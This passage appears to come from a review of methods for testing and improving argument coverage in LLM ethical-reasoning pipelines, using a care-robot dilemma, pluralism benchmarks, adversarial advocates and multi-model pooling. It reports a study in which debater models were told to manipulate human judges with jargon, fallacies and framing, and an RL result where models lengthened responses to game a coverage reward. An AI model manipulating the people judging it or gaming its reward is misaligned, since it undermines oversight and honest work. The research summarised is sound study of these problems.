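In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built their reference set from the views of 1,208 people chosen to represent the US population. The 60 questions covered political topics, such as gun control, and personal ones, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant answered three questions in a few sentences, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their own view. They also voted on at least ten statements by other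 participants. A clustering program grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 on average.

Adjusted for question difficulty, coverage ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3 and averaged 0.39. Even if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, coverage is only 0.69. On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, and the other seven models covered none.

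Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. About 66% of participants hold one of the two viewpoints that o4-mini covered on gun control, so weighting raises its score there from 0.33 to 0.66. The weighted score makes sense for judging whether a chatbot serves the public, but it is less useful for an argument set, because a consideration that only one participant in fifty raised can still be decisive.

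These scores do not mean that the models left out 60% of the relevant considerations. Participants rated whether they felt represented, and someone may read a fair one-line mention of their view and still give it a 3. The viewpoints also overlap. The program found 17 viewpoints on defunding the police, and participants approved 49% of the statements they saw from people outside their own group. People can also reach the same viewpoint for several reasons, so a missing viewpoint is not equivalent to a missing argument.

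The reference set in *PerSpectra* is closer to what a pipeline needs. It takes 762 positions, for and against, on 100 controversial topics from Kialo, a website where users build trees of pro and con arguments, and combines them with the more natural language of Reddit discussions. Each opinion appears in several wordings, so researchers can also test whether a model recognises two phrasings as the same point.

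### Training a model for coverage

Developers can also train models to improve coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) had small models write several responses to each prompt, scored each response, and adjusted the models towards those that scored above average for that prompt. They weighted coverage five times as heavily as uniqueness (the share of a response's perspectives that were distinct from one another) and added a small reward for correct formatting.

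Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept growing during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to raise coverage through length alone. In a pipeline that uses DF-QuAD, the resulting duplicates would also inflate a side's strength.

The other difficulty was matching generated perspectives to references. A program measured the similarity between each generated perspective and each reference, after masking words that both had copied from the question. A pair counted as a match only if each was the other's closest counterpart and their similarity passed a threshold. Neither could then be matched again. When Fu and colleagues trained a model without this rule, its score on prompts with five references fell from 54.6 to 39.4. Anyone who computes M ∩ H needs a similar rule, because otherwise a vague argument such as "consider the father's wishes" could match several specific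 ones.

On the researchers' own test set, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, scored 47.2 after training. When prompted for many perspectives, the untrained model scored 27.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On an adapted version of the Poole-Dayan benchmark, which an automated judge scored, the trained model did much better than the untrained one (0.428 against 0.337) but slightly worse than GPT-5.4 (0.441). The method seems to broaden what a small model writes, but the trained model's lead over the much larger GPT-5.4 on the first test may partly reflect practice at writing in the style of the references.

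The reward has no term for validity. A distinct perspective that matches nothing in the reference set does not lower the reward, so a generator trained on it could learn to add unsupported arguments alongside the good ones. In a pipeline, the scorer would then have to give the unsupported arguments low scores.

### Who writes the reference set

A language model wrote the references that Fu and colleagues call human perspectives. The references come from ValuePrism, a dataset in which a model generated values, rights and duties relevant to social situations, and people reviewed the results. Fu and colleagues then removed duplicates and had a model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. They acknowledge that the dataset may favour the values of majority groups.

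Human review makes a model-written reference list more trustworthy, but reviewers are probably better at correcting wrong entries than at noticing missing ones. If the generator resembles the model that wrote the list, both may omit the same arguments, and coverage will then look higher than it is.

References that come from people also have gaps. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States, and the *MoReBench* criteria come from experts in moral philosophy. A nurse would know that doctors sometimes advise patients to stop a heart medicine, but people in either group might not. Wu and Bodhwani suggest varying the reference set with the group whose views it should represent. Under their search criteria, they found four studies of Overton pluralism that used a general population and none that broke the reference set down by country or social group. For the care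 robot, a list by elderly patients might differ a good deal from one by their adult children, and the designer would have to decide whether to use one or both.

### How reliable the automated judges are

Because having people read every output is expensive, researchers usually have a language model judge which items match. The judge in *MoReBench* had a macro-F1 of about 76% when compared with human decisions. The F1 score combines the share of a judge's positive decisions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and macro-F1 averages this score over the classes, here "met" and "not met". A judge would get 76% if there were equal numbers of each class and it was right about 76% of the items in each.

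If such a judge checked the care-robot set, which contains nine of the panel's ten considerations, it would report about 2.9 gaps on average, of which 2.2 would not exist. It would estimate coverage at 71% instead of 90%, and it would miss the one real gap 24% of the time. Such a judge can still rank models over hundreds of dilemmas, provided it makes similar errors for each model. For a single decision, the gaps it lists are only possible gaps, which a person would need to check.

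However, the judge's errors may differ between models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate answers to the 15 political questions, using the participant's own statement and their ratings of other models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for simply averaging the participant's other ratings.

The reported rank correlation between the models' human and automated scores is 0.88, but each ranking replaced the human ratings of only one model, so the other seven scores still came from people. Ranking all eight models by the automated scores in the paper's table gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement is over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the automated judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge's scores for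 newer models on the same political questions (0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro) are therefore rough estimates.

### Swapping the sides

A side-swapping test needs no reference set. The tester asks the model for the best case that the robot should tell the daughter and, in a separate conversation, for the best case that it should not. The prompts should differ only in the word "not". After many repetitions, the tester compares how often the model refuses or returns "N/A" for each side, how long the arguments are, how many distinct points they make, how often they concede points to the other side, and how readers rate them without knowing which side the model favours.

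Refusals and length are easy to measure and can reveal a lot. In Bakke and Heggelund's fact-checking study, there were 94 refusals to support a claim and 2 to refute one. Quality is harder to compare, because the result depends on what the judge is asked to look for. In Han's audit, one set of responses seemed most lopsided under one scoring method and least lopsided under two others.

The designer can also apply the test to the whole pipeline by running the pipeline once on "the robot should tell the daughter" and once on "the robot should not tell the daughter". Arguments that support one proposal attack the other, so with a base score of 0.5 and the same arguments and scores, DF-QuAD gives two results that add up to 1. If telling her gets 0.6 and not telling her gets 0.55, the pipeline endorses both proposals, and the excess of 0.15 shows that it is biased towards whichever proposal the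 question contains. But the test can miss a generator that argues better for telling her under both wordings, because the results can be 0.6 and 0.4, which still add up to 1.

Developers test their models for political even-handedness. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue, and that Llama 4 answered with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who cite these statements, found that Llama 3.3 covered slightly more viewpoints than Llama 4 on both political and personal questions. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that reducing the lean made the answers more complete.

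Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged which of two answers was more politically slanted. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (correlation −0.41 between coverage and a score on which more negative values mean a stronger lean towards the Democrats). With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but the researchers offer a plausible explanation for it. A bland centrist answer seems neutral because it leaves out minority views, while an answer that includes them can strike readers as biased.

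A good result on a test of political even-handedness is some reason to expect that a generator will argue both sides when asked. But it is little evidence of whether the arguments omit anything, and it may not extend to questions that do not divide political parties, such as medical confidentiality.

### Changing what should not matter

If an irrelevant change to the prompt alters the argument set or the verdict, something is wrong, even if nobody knows which verdict was right. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 200 *MoReBench* dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it. The study simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro for advice. The conversations varied in the order of the two reasons, whether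 they came in one message or two, whether the user stated a view, and whether the user later added an irrelevant remark or a relevant new consideration. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge, rating the final advice from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of the responses, its ratings matched human ones exactly 86% of the time, while two people matched each other 94% of the time.

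Irrelevant remarks, such as talk about the weather, did not affect the advice. Reversing the order of the reasons switched the advice between for and against in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. The second reason had more influence, but this effect was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. Giving the reasons in separate messages instead of together switched the advice in 10–24% of cases. When the user stated a view, the average advice from GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2–6.5% of the scale, and in individual cases by up to 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

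The switching rates probably make the problem look larger than it is. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas without an obvious answer, where a small shift can move the advice across the midpoint. They also ran each condition with a single random seed, so some switches may be ordinary variation between runs. A designer who copies the test should first repeat the same prompt several times and use that switching rate as a baseline.

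In a pipeline, DF-QuAD gives the same result whatever the order of the arguments, but the order can still affect the generator or the scorer if either receives several arguments in one conversation.

The user's view is harder to keep out, since it often comes with the description of the case. If the daughter's brother writes "I'm sure she ought to know, but what should the robot do?", the generator may produce a fuller case for telling her. Tennant and colleagues found that the models' responses contained more language justifying the user's view once the user had stated it. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke real people's answers into separate claims and checked how many a model's answer included. Models systematically covered fewer claims when they knew what the user believed. A designer should therefore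 compare the argument sets with and without the user's opinion, even if the verdict stays the same.

A model could pass all of these tests by ignoring everything it reads, so the designer also has to change something that should affect the advice. Tennant and colleagues added relevant considerations against each model's first recommendation, for example that someone who wants to expose a resort's unethical practices has no internet access and leaves in two hours. On everyday dilemmas, this moved the advice by up to 0.66 points. On dilemmas about AI systems, new reasons in favour of an action moved Claude Opus 4.6's advice by only 0.15 on average, whereas reasons against still moved it. That looks like one-sidedness, but Tennant and colleagues did not check whether the reasons on each side were equally persuasive.

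### Sampling until nothing new appears

The last test is to run the same prompt repeatedly, merge duplicate arguments, and stop when new ones no longer appear. If the samples are independent, the tester can decide when to stop by using the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next argument will be new. This is roughly the number of arguments seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. For example, if each sample contains one argument and four arguments appear only once in 50 samples, the chance is about 8%. If only one argument appears once in 200 samples, the chance is about 0.5%.

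A low estimate means that the tester has seen nearly everything the model is likely to write in response to that prompt. It doesn't measure how important the rest is. If the point that the father may be competent to refuse treatment appears once in 500 samples, 50 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. If the point never appears, more samples won't reveal it, and the estimate will still fall to zero.

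The arguments a model produces depend on the prompt as well as the number of samples. In Zhu and Lazar's study, models included many more expert criteria when they had to list considerations than when they wrote an open answer. A tester can therefore sample one prompt until no new arguments appear and still find more with a different prompt.

The number of new arguments may also drop quickly even when the set is incomplete. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compares language models before and after alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. It suggests that a single answer from an aligned model often combines information that the original model would spread over several samples. If each answer already contains most of what the model tends to say, later answers will add little, and the tester may stop too early.

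Sampling is still worth doing because it takes little effort and distinguishes arguments the model rarely produces from those it doesn't produce at all. If the medical-advice question turns up in the fortieth sample, the designer can recover it by asking for more arguments, but if it never turns up under any prompt, the designer has to get it from another source.

### Equal numbers and unequal merits

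A designer using any of these comparisons may be tempted to make the two sides match. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a model may create a false balance if nobody has properly defined which answers are reasonable. A quota of arguments per side can create false balance even when every argument is true.

Suppose the father has collapsed, and the question is whether the robot should call an ambulance. The danger to his life is an argument for calling, with strength 0.9, and his dislike of hospitals is an argument against, with strength 0.4. With only these two arguments, the proposal to call ends at 0.75. If the designer requires five arguments per side, and the generator adds four distinct minor points to each at 0.4, combined support rises to 0.987 and combined attack to 0.922, so the proposal ends at 0.53. The easy case now looks close because DF-QuAD puts both combined strengths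 near the maximum of 1, which leaves little difference between them.

A fairer procedure gives both sides the same prompt, number of attempts and chance to reply, but lets the results differ. The generator should be free to stop when it runs out of good points. The designer then has to find out whether any difference comes from the merits of each side or from the model.

One test for imbalance is to change the facts of a case so that the merits reverse. In one version of the care-robot case, the father stopped taking his medicine out of confusion and is in serious danger. In the other, his doctor told him to stop and he is well. A fair generator should make the stronger case for telling the daughter in the first version and for keeping silent in the second. If it makes the stronger case for telling her in both, the facts cannot explain why that side is stronger. The test requires a pair of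 cases whose merits people agree on. Such pairs are easier to find among extreme cases than among close dilemmas, where a small bias is most likely to decide the verdict.

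## Assigning models to argue against each other

A designer who suspects that a generator neglects one side can use a separate generator for each side. In adversarial generation, one model argues for the proposed action, another argues against it, and each reads the other's case and replies. The semantics then computes the verdict from all the arguments and replies.

### How two advocates build an argument set

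For the care robot, the procedure could run like this:

1. Two models, or two copies of one model, receive the description of the case. One has to give the best separate reasons for telling the daughter, and the other the best reasons for keeping silent. Neither sees the other's output yet.
2. Each model receives the opposing list, replies to the arguments it can answer, and adds any new ones.
3. The exchange continues until a round adds nothing or reaches a fixed limit.
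4. The system merges duplicates and records each reply as an attack on the argument it answers. Scoring and computation then proceed as before.

In most research on debate between models, a person or another model reads the transcript and picks a winner. This procedure has no judge, so an eloquent argument can affect the verdict only by changing the scores.

A single model asked for pros and cons could write the same arguments as two opposing models, but the same bias affects both lists, and nothing requires the model to rebut the argument it is biased towards. In the earlier example where the generator rebutted only the confidentiality argument, an opposing model would have rebutted the other one.

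A critic reads the finished set of arguments and names what is missing, without taking a side. It can more easily notice points that neither advocate can use. For instance, the robot could first ask the father to tell his daughter himself. This option undermines both the case for telling her now and the case for saying nothing, so both advocates may leave it out.

### Critical questions for the opponent

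An instruction to argue against a proposal doesn't say where to look for objections. The seventeen critical questions that Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach to their template for practical reasoning can fill this gap. In the template, the case for telling the daughter has five parts. The father has stopped his medicine without her knowledge (circumstances), so the robot should tell her (action). She will then know (consequence) and get him to take it again (goal), which protects his life (value). Each question challenges one part or a link between parts, and so points to a possible missing argument. Three of them work as follows:

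- **Are the believed circumstances true?** The robot has seen missed doses and inferred a danger. If a doctor told the father to stop, there may be none. The opponent can raise this doubt even if the description never mentions a doctor.
- **Are there alternative ways of promoting the same value?** The robot could urge the father to tell his daughter himself, or contact his doctor.
- **Does the action have a side effect that demotes some other value?** The father may stop confiding in the robot and hide later symptoms, which would damage trust.

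Asking the first question recovers the medical advice that reversed the verdict in the earlier example. Answers to the second question belong in separate trees, because in the original tree they would count as reasons for silence.

In the insulin case, the questions helped Atkinson and Bench-Capon expand a disagreement between two philosophers into thirteen arguments. Four of these are about whether Hal or Carla has money, which only the person in question knows.

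However, none of the thirteen raises the objection that Hal enters Carla's house without permission. The model of the case contains only two values, life and freedom, and a person loses freedom only by running out of money. Trespass therefore demotes neither value, and the question about other values can't elicit this objection. A language model likewise has to identify a value before it can answer the question.

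### Why two advocates might find more than one investigator

The designer could instead ask one neutral investigator to look into both sides. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain in *Advocates* (1999) why this may work less well. They consider an employer who must pay people to search for evidence and can base their pay on the resulting decision but not on their effort.

Suppose an employer pays an investigator whenever there is a decision for either side, and a search for evidence on either side succeeds 40% of the time. Evidence on one side alone leads to a decision for that side, while balanced evidence, or none, leaves things as they are. An investigator who searches one side is paid 40% of the time. One who searches both is paid 2 · 0.4 · 0.6 = 48% of the time, because two successes cancel out. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so it is worthwhile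 only if the payment is at least 12.5 times the cost of a search.

If the employer instead hires two advocates and pays each only if their side wins, searching raises an advocate's chance of winning from 0 to 0.4 · 0.6 = 24%, even if the other advocate searches too. A payment of about 4.2 times the cost of searching is therefore enough to make it worthwhile. A neutral investigator who finds evidence for both sides also has a reason to hide one side's evidence, because a balanced result earns nothing. Advocates hide unfavourable evidence too, but each has an opponent who is looking for it.

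A prompted model doesn't weigh the effort of searching against a payment, so the calculation applies more directly to models trained with a reward for winning. The argument also assumes that advocates can withhold evidence but not invent it, but language models can do both.

There is also evidence that assigned opposition is less effective than sincere dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas.

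A model assigned to argue against the view it leans toward is like a devil's advocate. The comparison is limited because people may discount an objection when they know the speaker is playing a role, which a formula cannot do. But an assigned opponent may still write a weaker case, since the models in Carro and colleagues' debates were less persuasive when they argued against the view they leaned toward.

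### A defence lawyer for a judge that convicts too often

The most direct test of assigning a model to argue the other side comes from criminal law. Models that predict verdicts usually read a statement of facts written from the prosecution's point of view, and they predict guilty verdicts too often. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) added a defence lawyer, played by the same language model as the judge.

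The system works through three questions in order: whether the act meets the definition of the crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. At each stage, the judge gives a provisional answer, the lawyer challenges it or replies "No Objection", and the judge decides again, with instructions to adopt only points that fit the facts. An answer in the defendant's favour ends the case.

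In one case, a man of 76 attacked the defendant with a knife. Someone took the knife away, and the defendant held the attacker down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police came. The attacker died. The model acting as judge first decided that the danger had ended when the attacker lost the knife. The same model, acting as lawyer, pointed out that the attacker had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had called the police twice. The judge then accepted self-defence. The lawyer's points were all in the statement of facts, but the model had passed over them as judge.

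Jeong and Lee tested the system on 3,412 South Korean judgments, of which 2,121 were acquittals. The table compares it with a prompt that uses the same three stages but has no lawyer:

| Model | Innocent defendants convicted, without and with lawyer (%) | Guilty defendants acquitted, without and with lawyer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.5 → 16.7 | 10.0 → 31.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.2 → 29.9 | 1.2 → 36.1 |
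| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7 → 46.4 | 45.1 → 19.1 |

For Qwen, the share of correct verdicts rises from about 44% to 78%. But the correct verdict is acquittal in 62% of these cases, so any change that produces more acquittals tends to raise that share. If only 5% of 1,000 defendants were innocent, the same error rates would mean about 34 fewer wrongful convictions and 202 more wrongful acquittals. Jeong and Lee accept this kind of trade-off because a wrongful conviction is irreversible. With Llama, the lawyer instead led the judge to convict more innocent people.

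Results on larger commercial models are also mixed. The lawyer reduced wrongful convictions from 76.8% to 62.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 59.7% to 58.5% for GPT-4.1 mini.

To measure the lawyer's effect, Jeong and Lee ran the full system on Qwen with and without the lawyer, using two other sets of cases whose acquittals are synthetic. On one set, the lawyer reduced both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. On the other, it cut wrongful convictions from 38.8% to 23.2% but raised wrongful acquittals from 2.0% to 21.6%, so overall accuracy did not improve. They describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the boundary between guilty and not guilty without sharpening the reasoning.

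They also replaced the lawyer with an ordinary critic that had no duty to defend anyone. On the second set, wrongful convictions rose to 56.4%, higher than with no second role. This suggests that an opponent works better than a critic that checks whether reasoning is sound, but it is weaker evidence about a critic asked specifically for missing considerations.

The strength of the opposition depends on its prompt. A milder version of the lawyer left wrongful convictions on the South Korean cases at 58.8%, compared with 16.7% for the standard version. In criminal law, the presumption of innocence provides a principle for choosing between them. Someone could argue for a similar presumption against telling the daughter, because the robot cannot take the disclosure back. But that presumption is a moral judgment, and a designer makes it in advance by assigning an opponent to only one side.

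An argument pipeline would avoid some of the errors. Of Qwen's 404 wrongful acquittals, 370 came at the first stage, and in roughly 68% of those the judge concluded in its reasoning that the act met the definition of the crime but then gave the opposite label. An argument pipeline uses a formula to compute the label from the arguments, so the label can't contradict them in this way.

### Models that argue both sides and still take one

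*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that can argue either side well also treats both sides evenly when it judges them. It uses ten sets of questions that divide people, including a set of 43 moral dilemmas on which no more than 70% of human respondents gave the same answer. Five models answered the questions, judged short arguments for each side, and debated.

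In the judging task, one copy of a model wrote up to 100 words for each side, and another copy scored each text separately from 0 to 10. The average gap between the two sides was 1.13 points. The researchers conclude that models can generally argue either side about equally well. But most texts scored high, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

In the debates, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. On the moral dilemmas, GPT-4o gave a neutral answer 84% of the time when asked directly, but declared a tie in only 30% of debates. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 40% and 1%.

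Changing the debaters had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues infer that a judge keeps its own stance whatever the debaters write. The tie rates alone don't establish this, since a judge could declare ties just as often and still pick different winners.

Replacing the judge with an argumentation semantics such as DF-QuAD removes the judge's final choice, but the arguments still need scores. If each side has one argument and their scores differ by 0.113 (1.13 points on a 10-point scale), DF-QuAD moves a proposal from 0.5 to only about 0.56 or 0.44. A rule that accepts anything above 0.5 still turns this small gap into a verdict. When models scored the two sides of the moral dilemmas separately, exact ties occurred in only 21–60% of cases, depending on the model. A designer could instead treat results close to 0.5 as undecided and pass them to a person.

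### When each model sees the other's case

In the procedure above, both advocates write their opening arguments before seeing each other's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, provide evidence for this choice. They took 1,000 heavily disputed posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash agree on who was to blame, without assigning them sides. Some debates were parallel, with both models answering before seeing each other's response, and others were sequential.

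In the first round of parallel debates, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66% of posts. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 could read its answer, they agreed on nearly 90%. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed on only about 40%. A statistical model of all the debates suggests that each earlier verdict within a round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 giving the same verdict by 9.2. The odds were multiplied by 5.2 for Gemini and by 1.03, or practically no effect, for Claude.

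In parallel debates, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict on 3.1% of posts against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict on 28% and Gemini on 41%. GPT-4.1 was therefore the least likely of the three models to change its position under this procedure, although it was the most likely to conform under the other. A designer who tested it in only one kind of debate could easily misjudge how much independent opposition it would provide.

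Agreement also narrowed the reasons the models gave. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the two models' values grew by 30–60% in parallel debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6–17% in those that never reached consensus. The labels are rough, since their overlap with a human reader's was only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the results suggest that a designer should collect arguments from every round, because the final statements may omit some of the values the models started with.

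Instructions can keep the models on opposing sides. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to prioritise convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts and reached consensus less often. Continued opposition is useful for producing a set of arguments, though it would be a drawback if the aim were agreement. The three models were released in or before early 2025 and do not use extended reasoning, so newer ones may respond differently.

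### Style that survives rebuttal

An opponent can expose a bad argument, but the judge may still be misled by how it is presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each participant read a six-turn debate about a detective story they had not read, in which one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

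The researchers ran 68 debates based on four stories. In 64 of them, they had one side use a technique that exploits a known weakness in human judgment: jargon, logical fallacies, greater length, or a favourable framing placed early. They used each technique equally often for the true and the false accusation, so that they could separate its effect from the merits of the accusation.

The techniques shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The largest estimate was for length, but the longer texts also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of that effect may have been a legitimate response to the added reason.

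The 8.6-point figure is probably larger than the typical effect of these techniques. Liu and colleagues first showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They also instructed the debaters to use the techniques, so the study doesn't show how often models would use them unprompted.

Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the debates with a model judge, the second speaker had the advantage instead. But each story had a fixed speaking order, and there were only four stories, so the gap may partly be due to some mysteries being easier than others. If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was around 52%, hardly better than guessing between two suspects.

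Recognising the manipulation may have helped. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Neither comparison proves cause and effect, since more careful readers might do better anyway.

In a pipeline, the same techniques can sway the scorer. A designer could reduce the risk by having another model restate every argument in one plain sentence before scoring. This would remove jargon and padding, but it could also remove a detail that gave the argument its force.

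### What an opponent can miss or add

Two copies of one model have the same training and tend to miss the same points. OBJECTION shows that a change of role can still bring out points that the model produces only when it has to look for them. Changing roles doesn't help with points that the model misses in both roles. Using different models as advocates may help, provided they don't miss the same points.

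An advocate trying to win in limited space also does best by making a few strong points rather than covering everything, and has no reason to mention a point that helps the other side. The opponent may supply that point, but neither has much reason to mention a third option that would beat both of theirs. None of these four studies compared the models' arguments with a reference set, so they show how opposition changes verdicts but not how much it improves coverage.

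A model that must always object will also produce weak objections, as will a model that must give a set number of arguments per side. In the original care-robot case, seven distinct objections scored at 0.1 each would raise the combined attack from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 · 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.81. This is just above the support of 0.8, so the verdict would reverse.

In Jeong and Lee's study, police investigators rated the lawyer's arguments from 50 cases at 4.86 out of 5 for staying within the facts, so an assigned opponent does not have to make things up. The lawyer's prompt allowed it to answer "No Objection". In an ethical pipeline, that option would have the same drawback as "N/A". It is safer to require an attempt from both advocates and exclude arguments below a minimum score. The designer should then check whether the excluded arguments would together have changed the verdict, because several small harms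 can add up to a serious one.

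## Combining arguments from several models

Copies of one model tend to omit the same points, so a designer can collect arguments from models by different developers, or from models given different evidence, and compute one verdict from the pooled set. This helps only if the models omit different points and the pooling step keeps arguments that only one model produced.

### From several lists to one argument set

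Each model first writes its arguments without seeing the others'. The system then matches arguments that make the same point, merges the matches or keeps them separate, scores the arguments and applies the semantics. Some systems score before they merge.

Suppose three models each write one argument for telling the daughter and one against, in the version of the case where the father stopped his medicine on medical advice. All three argue that telling her protects his life (0.8). Two object that he asked for confidentiality (0.6), and only the third mentions the medical advice (0.7). With a neutral starting point, the verdict under DF-QuAD depends on the merging:

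| Treatment of the six arguments | Support | Attack | Result | Tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all six | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Merge only true duplicates | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.46 | No |
| Merge all three objections and average their scores | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.58 | Yes |

Duplicate arguments make a position look better supported than it is unless they are merged. But merging too aggressively absorbs the medical advice into the confidentiality argument, and the minority consideration that should have decided the case then has almost no effect.

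Pooling arguments can also give a different result from voting. Taken separately, each model's pair of arguments favours telling her, because the reason for telling her has a weight of 0.8 and the objections have weights of 0.6 and 0.7. A vote would therefore be unanimous in favour of telling her. When the arguments are pooled, the two distinct objections together outweigh the one reason for telling her.

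Systems usually match arguments with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are and is 1 for identical lists. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026) merge two arguments if their similarity is at least 0.5 and both attack, or both support, the same argument. The second condition prevents "his doctor told him to stop" from being merged with "no doctor told him to stop", which an embedding model might rate as similar.

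A similarity threshold of 0.5 may be too low to distinguish different reasons for the same side. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of 0.70–0.72 between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. They used a different embedding model and mostly creative prompts, so the figures don't transfer directly. But they also found that similarity only modestly predicts whether two responses express the same idea, which is a problem for any threshold.

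A better test for merging two arguments is whether the same reply would answer both. "A promise of silence does not cover a danger to life" answers the confidentiality argument but not the argument from medical advice, so the two should stay separate. This matters even more in the Gorur framework, where merged arguments share their attackers and supporters. If the two were merged by mistake, a reply to the confidentiality argument would also weaken the argument from medical advice.

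Gorur and colleagues tried two ways of combining the scores of merged arguments, the average and the maximum. With averaging, a new supporting argument can lower the proposal's score. In the original two-argument case, with support of 0.8 and attack of 0.6, suppose a second model adds a weaker version of the supporting argument, scored 0.3. The average is 0.55, which is less than the attack, so the proposal falls from 0.6 to 0.475 and the robot keeps silent, even though the new argument was for telling her. The guarantee that a new pro argument never lowers the result applies only after merging. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but the merged argument then always gets the score of whichever model rated it highest.

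### MArgE

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the Freedman method to several models. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each write up to three arguments about a claim and choose how many of them support it. In the deeper version, each model also writes up to three arguments about each of its own arguments. The system then either keeps every argument or merges those whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

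GPT-4o mini scores the pooled arguments but writes none of them. It assigns each argument one of seven labels, from "certain" (0.95) to "uncertain" (0.05). The claim's starting score is either a neutral 0.5 or GPT-4o mini's own estimate, which ranges from "true" (0.95) to "false" (0.05). DF-QuAD then computes the claim's final score.

The table shows accuracy on 500 claims from each of the three datasets that Freedman and colleagues used. The argument trees here have one level.

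| Method | Misconceptions | General-knowledge puzzles | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.710 | 0.652 | 0.564 |
| Mistral 7B alone | 0.702 | 0.604 | 0.554 |
| Phi-3 Mini alone | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.602 |
| Majority vote of the three models | 0.724 | 0.642 | 0.570 |
| Vote of three separate trees, neutral start | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.568 |
| Pooled tree, neutral start | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
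| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |
| Vote of three separate trees, GPT-4o mini's estimate | 0.823 | 0.782 | 0.682 |
| Pooled tree, GPT-4o mini's estimate | 0.837 | 0.797 | 0.715 |

The fairest test of pooling compares the pooled tree with a vote among separate trees, since both use the same generators, prompts and scorer. The pooled tree does better in all six comparisons, but only by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The care-robot example shows one way this advantage could arise.

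Most of the accuracy comes from elsewhere. Starting from GPT-4o mini's estimate instead of 0.5 adds 13.3 points on average, far more than any other design choice. Averaged over the three datasets, the pooled tree with that estimate is right 78.3% of the time, and GPT-4o mini alone is right 78.5% of the time. (A second level of arguments raises the pooled figure to 79.1%.)

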